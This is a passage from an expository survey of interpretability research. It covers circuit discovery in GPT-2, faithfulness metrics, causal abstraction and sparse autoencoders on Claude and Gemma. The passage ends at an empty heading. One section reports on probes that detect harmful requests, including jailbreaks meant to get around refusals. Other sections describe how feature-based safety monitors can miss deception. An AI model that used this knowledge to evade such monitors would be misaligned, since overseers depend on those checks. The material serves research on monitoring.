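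The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards, checking at each stage which earlier heads affected the ones they had just found. They identified 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | At "went", store that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
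| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and record the same position |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", pass this on to the Name Movers' queries |
| Name Mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over if the Name Movers are missing |

The four heads from the patching experiment are the S-Inhibition heads, which reduce the Name Movers' attention to the subject (S), John.

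The researchers tested some of these roles separately. To check that Name Movers copy names, they took the vector for a name early in the model and multiplied it by a Name Mover's output weights, as if the head were attending only to that name. The name's logit was among the five highest over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Other roles are less certain. Induction heads usually continue a repeated sequence, predicting B when A appears again after an earlier "A B". Wang and colleagues did not work out how these heads supply a position in this task. They also left the MLPs out of their explanation, even though the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

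### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept $3.10/3.56 \approx 87\%$ of the full model's logit difference. This percentage measures the circuit's *faithfulness*, in the narrow sense of how closely it matches the model's output.

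A circuit can be faithful while leaving out half the mechanism. If a model had two independent ways of finding Mary, either one alone would score 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the full model to remain similar when both lose the same heads. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit, then

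$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$. It was small when they removed random sets or whole groups. But a search for the worst case found sets for which it reached 3.09, almost the whole original logit difference, so the circuit failed its hardest test.

*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, a low threshold.

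Faithfulness was a poor way to choose between circuits. A simpler circuit, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did. But it did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

Surprisingly, removing all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, took over their function. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads developed because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

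### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes in method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specified, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position, or when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average.

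Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4.5 and 1. Averaging first gives $2.75/3.25 \approx 85\%$. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on individual sentences.

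Knowing a network's algorithm does not settle which ablation is correct. Miller and colleagues tested ablations on a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a program for calculating what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the characters. Replacing its activation with one from another text changes nothing, since the positions are the same, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros destroys the positions, so the connection seems essential. Both results are right, but they answer different questions. For GPT-2, zero ablation tests what makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation tests what determines which name it outputs, given that it outputs one.

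### Automated circuit discovery

Finding the 26 heads took a lot of manual work, and researchers soon automated the search. ACDC, a method from 2023, goes backwards through the network and deletes every connection whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. This is slow because GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its heads and MLPs. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. For example, if an activation differs by 2 between two sentences, and the logit difference changes by 0.3 per unit of that activation, the estimated effect is 0.6. The true relationship is rarely linear, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences.

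The results can be unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small varied from one input to the next, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. EAP's estimates varied more. The researchers then repeated whole searches on randomly resampled versions of the same data, using three models and three tasks. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of their combined connections. Rewording the prompts had less effect, with an overlap of 80%.

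Changing the search settings could affect the circuit more than changing the data. In the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, EAP-IG found a different circuit under each of two settings for the task of choosing a year later than a given one. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, but the two shared only 9% of their connections. Overlaps were also low on the name task, but those circuits disagreed with the model on roughly 70 to 80% of prompts, so their overlaps are weak evidence of how much good circuits would differ. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 80%.

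Some of this instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so a search that pools templates mixes several circuits together. Its method, CEAP, was at least as stable as EAP-IG under resampling. In image models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reached overlaps above 95% between searches with different random seeds. But a stable search can still return a circuit that doesn't work on its own. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports an EAP-IG circuit that scored a perfect 1.00 on a patching test but only 0.35 when it had to do the task alone.

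Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use regression to predict later activations from earlier ones and keep only the strongest relationships, which requires no interventions. On a benchmark that included the name task, the method matched EAP-IG's accuracy with much less computation. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it identifies which components depend on which, but not the causal effect of each connection.

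### Subnetworks that barely overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, asked whether there is a single circuit to find. They searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do the name task with everything else set to zero. They then searched again, penalizing reuse of connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common, and GPT-2 gave the right name every time with either set. Across 20 such searches, average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in every set.

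Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads that take over only after damage. This conclusion is open to doubt, because removing the first set from the model reduces accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remain. Two independent mechanisms should not fail together. Either the 96 connections they share are crucial, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

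The smallest subnetwork they found has three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. Plausibly, the head attends equally to every word because its queries and keys receive no input. John appears twice and Mary once, so the head lowers John's logit more, leaving Mary's higher. If so, this subnetwork's answer depends on how often each name appears, and it uses a head that normally works against the correct answer. It would then be a circuit that performs the task without explaining how GPT-2 usually does it.

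### Testing an algorithm with interchange interventions

Wang and colleagues described both where the computation happens and what it is. An automated search returns only a list of components or connections, which someone still has to interpret.

*Causal abstraction* is a formal way of testing such an interpretation. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes it as a framework that defines when two causal models are equivalent, in this case a neural network and an algorithm it may implement. Researchers propose a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's inner variables. If the mapping is right, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

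A simple algorithm for the name task needs one inner variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated. The algorithm then outputs the other name. In "Mary and John …, John gave", the variable is "second" and the output is Mary. In "Alice and Bob …, Alice gave", the variable is "first". An *interchange intervention* takes the variable's value from the Alice sentence and inserts it into the Mary sentence, so the algorithm now outputs John. Researchers make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether it also outputs John. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

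Wang and colleagues had in effect already made this swap in the last row of the patching table. The average result was −1.96, which means that GPT-2 switched to John, as the algorithm predicts. Its preference was weaker than usual because the four heads also carry some information about the name, and the algorithm has no variable for that information.

A variable need not correspond to whole heads or neurons, so *distributed alignment search* trains a rotation of the activations to make a few of the new coordinates hold the variable. For example, suppose a network stores a variable as the sum of two neurons. If their activations are (1, 3) in the original run and (4, 2) in the donor run, the sums are 4 and 6. Replacing the original sum with the donor sum, while keeping the original difference of −2, gives (2, 4), so the variable takes its donor value even though neither neuron does.

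### How many explanations fit a tiny network

Passing such a test would be more convincing if only one explanation could pass it. In an earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was the case in networks small enough to list the possible explanations. They distinguished two strategies for finding an explanation. In *where-then-what*, researchers find a circuit and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did. In *what-then-where*, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that match its variables.

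Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only A is 1 or only B is 1.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
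| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting with circuits, the researchers found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The number is so large because the function a neuron computes depends on which activations count as "true", and each choice allows further choices in the next layer. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if anything above 0.25 counts as "true", but AND if the threshold is 0.75.

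Starting with algorithms, they tested only the two in the table and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms passed, so by this causal test the same network "implements" two different procedures, each in several places.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, probably because a network that has to compute more functions has less room for alternatives.

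XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so it rules out far fewer explanations than a language task would. The same algorithm in two different places also counts as two explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models has to show why it would.

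### Mappings powerful enough to fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic problem. Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear mappings such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, essentially any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer retains enough information to tell all inputs apart and that, for any desired output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A complex enough mapping can then work out what the input was, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose an activation that makes the network do it, so the match can be perfect even if the network does not run the algorithm itself.

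The researchers showed that such mappings can also be learned in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, and the one-variable algorithm for the name task. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in untrained models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear mapping approached perfect accuracy only after full training, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

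Flexible probes cause the same problem when they memorise their labels, and intervening on the model does not fix it. The problem showed up when Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another. Its accuracy on the second set was low, whereas a mapping that had found the variable "which name is repeated" should work for any names.

### Restricting the mappings, or accepting several explanations

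The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear ones where there is reason to believe that the model stores the relevant features linearly, but they could not formally justify this preference. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some empirical support. It reports no known causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. Researchers had mostly looked for linear representations, however, which weakens this evidence. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation in a way that requires linear maps of limited size. This prevents a mapping from doing the whole computation, but it doesn't guarantee that only one mapping will fit. Méloux and colleagues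 had already found many explanations of XOR without elaborate mappings.

The alternative is to accept that several explanations may be valid. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict or control the model. Chen and colleagues likewise propose treating a discovered circuit as one of many that can do a task.

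Wang and colleagues had tested a prediction of this kind. If GPT-2 finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk, and the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was only 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the increase. The researchers had used the circuit to find a real weakness, though they admitted that one could have found it without the circuit. The three-step algorithm gets only part of the result right. It discards both names and has nothing left to output, whereas GPT-2 still gave Mary the higher probability about 77% of the time.

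## Dictionaries of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma

Wang and colleagues knew which properties to look for in GPT-2, because their task involved little besides names and positions. For most texts, nobody can list in advance the properties that a language model represents. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) produces a list from the activations alone. In 2024, Anthropic used SAEs to extract millions of candidate features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Other researchers then tested SAEs on smaller open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2, and many of their results were disappointing.

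### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. For an SAE, the input is an activation vector $x$, usually the residual stream at one layer and one token position. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

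Each number in $z$ is the activation of one dictionary entry, and each entry has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat x$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry's activation, plus a constant. Researchers usually call the entries features, though they still have to show that an entry matches a property the model represents.

In a common version, $\sigma$ is a ReLU and training minimises

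$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries' activations, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. This term pushes most activations to zero. Researchers want this because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a large collection of texts covers many concepts but any one sentence contains only a few.

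For example, suppose that $x = (3.1, 3.9)$ and that the dictionary has three entries, with the directions (1, 0) for bridges, (0, 1) for San Francisco and (0.6, 0.8) for the Golden Gate Bridge. The first two entries together reconstruct $x$ exactly, with activations of 3.1 and 3.9. The Golden Gate entry alone, with an activation of 4.98, gives (2.99, 3.98), a squared error of 0.02. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.70 for the pair and $0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52$ for the single entry, so training favours the single entry. If $\lambda = 0.001$, training favours the pair, whose loss is 0.007 compared with 0.025 for the single entry. The same activation can therefore be represented as one feature or two depending on $\lambda$, which is not part of the language model.

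Newer variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity. The penalty on the sum of the activations pushes them slightly too low. In the example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the best activation for the Golden Gate entry is 4.93, not 4.98. A *TopK* SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations. A *JumpReLU* SAE sets every activation below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If the encoder computes 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98 for the three entries, a threshold of 4.5 leaves only the 4.98. An ordinary ReLU would have to subtract 3.9 from each to set the first two to zero, which would reduce the third to 1.08. The penalty for a JumpReLU SAE counts the active entries instead of adding up their activations. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2, uses the JumpReLU design.

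In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that counting active entries controls only how often entries are active on average. A few entries can therefore be active on more than a tenth of all tokens, often with no discernible meaning, as long as others are active less often. An extra penalty on frequent entries removed most of them but made reconstruction slightly worse. The transcoder, another relative of the SAE, approximates what an MLP layer computes instead of reconstructing an activation.

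### Labelling the entries and steering with them

Training produces numbered directions without names, far too many for people to examine. Researchers therefore give a second language model texts on which a direction is strongly active, usually with others on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. To score the resulting label, they ask a language model to use only the label to predict the direction's activation on new texts, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

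A label made this way describes only what an entry responds to. To find out what the entry does to the model's output, researchers *clamp* it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value $\alpha$. They also add back the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that its errors do not disturb the model. If entry $f$ has activation $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, the new activation vector is

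$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f.$$

In the example, clamping the Golden Gate entry from 4.98 to 10 moves the vector from (3.1, 3.9) to about (6.1, 7.9). This is ordinary steering, except that the direction comes from the dictionary instead of labelled examples.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the method famous. Anthropic trained SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of the model, the largest with about 34 million entries. Some entries responded to concrete things such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to abstractions such as errors in computer code or sycophantic praise. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers clamped an entry for transit infrastructure to five times its highest normal activation, Claude's directions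 to a grocery store down the street changed from walking there to walking across a bridge. Anthropic also built a version of the chatbot, Golden Gate Claude, that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers whatever the topic.

These demonstrations showed that some entries had the effects their labels suggested, but not how many of the millions did. Anthropic believed that a complete set would need orders of magnitude more than 34 million entries, although, as Ronge and colleagues object, it never said precisely what would make a set complete.

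### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using public SAEs with about 32,000 entries per layer. They reproduced the basic results. An entry in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they clamped its activation to a higher value, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

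Other labels were wrong. An entry in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responded to the token "coff". The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the entry while the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Similarly, an entry labelled as being about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as being about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, was active after "cup of" even when the cup contained poison, but not on the word "coffee" by itself. An entry labelled as being about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

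Steering with a well-labelled entry could also be erratic. Clamping a tennis entry slightly upwards changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger setting produced tennis.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common such failures are. Their dictionaries were also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest. But the coffin case shows how an error in a plausible label can go unnoticed. Someone who tested the entry only on texts about drinks would find that it responded to coffee and have no reason to try texts about funerals.

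### Splitting, absorption and missing activations

Making the dictionary larger changes which features it contains. Anthropic's SAE with one million entries had one for San Francisco, the SAE with four million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. This is known as *feature splitting*. Splitting would be harmless if each finer entry had a distinct meaning. Ronge and colleagues tested this on five coffee-related entries from a single layer of Llama. For each entry, they chose ten terms to fit its label, such as "WiFi" for the entry about cafés and "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee. The matching entry was the most active for only two of the five groups of terms, so the labels overstated how distinct the entries were.

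A subtler problem is *feature absorption*, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" as (0, 1), so its activation on "short" is (1, 1). A dictionary with one entry for each direction needs both entries to rebuild this vector, with activations that sum to 2. If the second entry's direction is the diagonal, that entry can rebuild the vector alone, with an activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Both solutions are exact, but the diagonal one is sparser, so training favours it. The entry for "starts with S" is then active on "sun", "silver" and "sample", but not on "short", because the entry for "short" already includes the "starts with S" direction.

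The usual labelling method can't detect this. Every text on which the first entry is active contains a word starting with S, so the label looks perfect. The error is in the texts on which the entry is inactive, and there are far too many of those to read.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such omissions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model texts on which an entry was active and asked it to write ten similar ones. An entry's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it is active. They tested a Gemma Scope SAE with a million entries, trained on the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Of 1,347 entries with excellent interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges checked whether the new texts were poor imitations. They rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate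 an entry as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

The modest failure rate of about 6% probably understates the problem, because the researchers had to leave out rare entries and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of all entries in SAEs of this size. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 entries to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It fell even in Matryoshka SAEs, a variant designed to reduce the problems of large dictionaries.

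If small dictionaries miss features and large ones break them up, there may be no right size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They first inserted entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary and found that many entries could be divided further. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

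### Probing for harmful intent and 113 other comparisons

Researchers cannot check a dictionary directly because nobody knows the correct features of a language model. Smith and colleagues reasoned that a good dictionary should at least help with some practical task. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Some harmful requests came with a *jailbreak*, text meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

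The researchers used 4,046 examples to train ordinary linear probes on the residual stream and other probes on the activations of SAE entries. They then tested both on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected the SAE to help there because a probe that reads only a few meaningful entries is less likely to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

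The ordinary probe generalized better instead. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE entry could separate even the training examples well. Probes that read about twenty entries did almost perfectly on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

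This was partly because the SAE had lost information. On the unfamiliar data, a linear probe trained on the reconstruction $\hat x$ scored 0.048 lower than one trained on $x$. But Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the problem was due to the SAEs. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary could not represent it with a few entries.

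Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, made a related objection in the discussion that followed. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into understandable parts, he would not expect a probe on a few of those parts to generalise much better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers benefit from using few concepts, and provided little evidence about the quality of the dictionary. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept. The objection is fair about whether SAE probes should beat ordinary ones, but it does not explain why the reconstruction lost information that the original activation contained.

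One task could also have been a bad choice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a headline had made the front page. They asked whether someone who already had five standard methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

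They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured an SAE. Adding SAE probes gave no average gain when they cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one of the two answers rare. When they deliberately mislabelled some examples, an SAE probe did no better on average than ordinary logistic regression. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, such as by being in another language, the SAE probe was often worse.

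In one of these, the task was to recognise the phrase "living room". The most relevant of the eight entries in the SAE probe had the label "mentions of living rooms", but the probe also used one about materials for scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant entry improved the result on the changed texts, so irrelevant entries were partly responsible for the poor performance. On another task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the same pruning did not help, and the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight entries. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers were misled several times by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative.

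### AxBench and the quality of labels

Steering might be a fairer test, since Golden Gate Claude was the method's best-known success. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in each of two layers of two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of SAE entries, so the test in effect measured whether an entry did what its label described.

The steered models had to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. Another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(0.5+0.5+1) = 1.5$, and any zero makes the score zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of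 the methods detected the concepts in a text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE entry with the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, more than five times as well as the SAE. Even the difference between two averages steered better than an SAE entry, and it needs no dictionary, just a few dozen labelled examples of each kind.

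In the last two rows, choosing the entry with the help of labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Many of the original labels must therefore have described their entries poorly. The results also show that a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model express it. This is even clearer with linear probes, which are excellent at detection but almost useless for steering.

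Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels accounted for part of the SAEs' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched SAE entries to tags by how often each entry was active in posts with the tag, kept up to 50 of the best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several sites, the entries now steered Gemma about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also improved with the new labels and still outperformed the SAE entries.

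This makes the AxBench result look too harsh, at least for well-chosen entries. Jørgensen and Hansen had also screened the entries for signs that they could influence the output, but skipping this step made little difference. Entries selected only for what they responded to mostly had the matching effect when clamped. But these were the best matches in a large dictionary, so they are weak evidence about a typical entry. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

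### The strong feature hypothesis

Better SAEs might fix many of these faults, but Lewis Smith argued in 2024 that a flawless dictionary could still leave a model's computation unexplained. Smith accepted that models represent many properties as directions, but disputed the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that everything a model computes consists of such directions and that each has a meaning people can understand on its own. If that were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model, and one could establish that the model was safe by going through the list.

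One objection is that a feature's activation itself needs an explanation. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active on Arabic text. Saying that the model recognises Arabic "with its Arabic feature" explains little about how it does so. The activation could come from a simple check for Arabic letters or from something sensitive to grammar. The label "Arabic text" fits both mechanisms, but they would behave differently on Persian, which uses nearly the same script.

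Smith also doubted that a model must have a feature for everything it knows, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program probably represents the board internally, but it still has to find a legal move on that internal board, which is much the same problem as finding one on the real board. At some point it must act correctly without consulting another representation. Its knowledge that knights move in an L-shape may therefore be spread over many small operations, and a dictionary of features may have no entry for the rule. Likewise, if a program prefers a move because it has searched two hundred moves ahead, there may be no single activation that contains the reason.

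Scaling up the dictionary does not help with this. At the extreme, an SAE could have one entry for every text in its training data. It would then reconstruct everything without explaining anything, like the bare list of twenty pictures for the network that sorted eggs and cubes.

This does not prove that language models keep important knowledge in such a scattered form. Chess programs with a built-in search are an unusually favourable example, since a language model has no such component. But the argument does establish that failing to find an entry for deception in a model would not show that the model cannot deceive, even though finding one would be informative.

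### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers do not yet know which concept to look for. In AxBench and the probing studies, researchers named a concept in advance and tested whether an SAE could detect it or produce it in the model's output. Other methods, such as labelling examples or writing a prompt, do this well, but they require knowing the concept first.

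Their main evidence comes from work by some of the same researchers on what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the entries that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods such as topic modelling, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Other researchers used SAEs to compare two versions of the language model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. A similar analysis of the human judgements used to train chatbots found that people had often preferred toxic answers.

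Errors in the dictionary matter less for this purpose. Once researchers have used an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, they can mark which headlines are about protests and test the hypothesis without the SAE. This test corrects for the error if the entry missed half of those headlines or also responded to something else. A safety monitor that relied on the entry's activations would be affected by all of its errors.

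Smith and colleagues had a small success of this kind. Among the entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests was one for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to treat every question as safe. The researchers removed such differences before making their comparison, which probably improved the ordinary probes as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find flaws of this sort without an SAE, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest. The case for using SAEs for discovery is therefore stronger than the case for using them as detectors, but ordinary probes can also be used for discovery. And the studies of headlines and human judgements explain patterns in data, not how a language model produces an output.

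### Reading one decision from a dictionary

Suppose the employer's model answers "No" to an applicant, and an SAE entry labelled "gap in employment" is active on the last token of the prompt. The label is a guess that someone should check against the CV. The entry might respond to the word "gap" in any context, just as an entry in Llama responded to "exposure" in both photography and chemistry. The absence of an active entry labelled "woman" also proves little, because a more specific entry, perhaps for women's colleges, could have absorbed that information.

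The next step would be to clamp the gap entry to zero and run the model again. Suppose the logit for "No" is originally 1.5 higher than the logit for "Yes", but 0.5 lower than it after clamping. The model would now invite the applicant, so the entry affected the decision on this CV. Suppose also that clamping a second entry, labelled "lacks the required licence", has exactly the same effect.

At least two algorithms fit these results. Model C might start at −2.5 and add 2 for each unit of activation of either entry. Model D might start at −0.5 and add 2 only if both entries are active. If each entry has an activation of 1, both models give 1.5 for this applicant, and both give −0.5 when either entry is clamped to zero. Clamping both entries to zero at once would distinguish the models, because Model C would give −2.5 and Model D would still give −0.5. Testing another applicant, who has the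 licence but a longer gap that gives the first entry an activation of 2, would also distinguish them, because only Model C would reject that applicant.

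## How large language models add two numbers

To see how a model combines its features, researchers looked for a task on which they could trace those features all the way to the output. Addition suits this because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, few enough to run a model on all of them and see exactly when each of its parts is active. Large language models also learn to add from ordinary text, whereas the small transformers that learned modular addition were trained on nothing else. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three research groups published accounts of how large language models add. One describes a large collection of narrow rules, another a rotation much like the Clock, and the third a pair of parallel calculations.

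### A bag of heuristics

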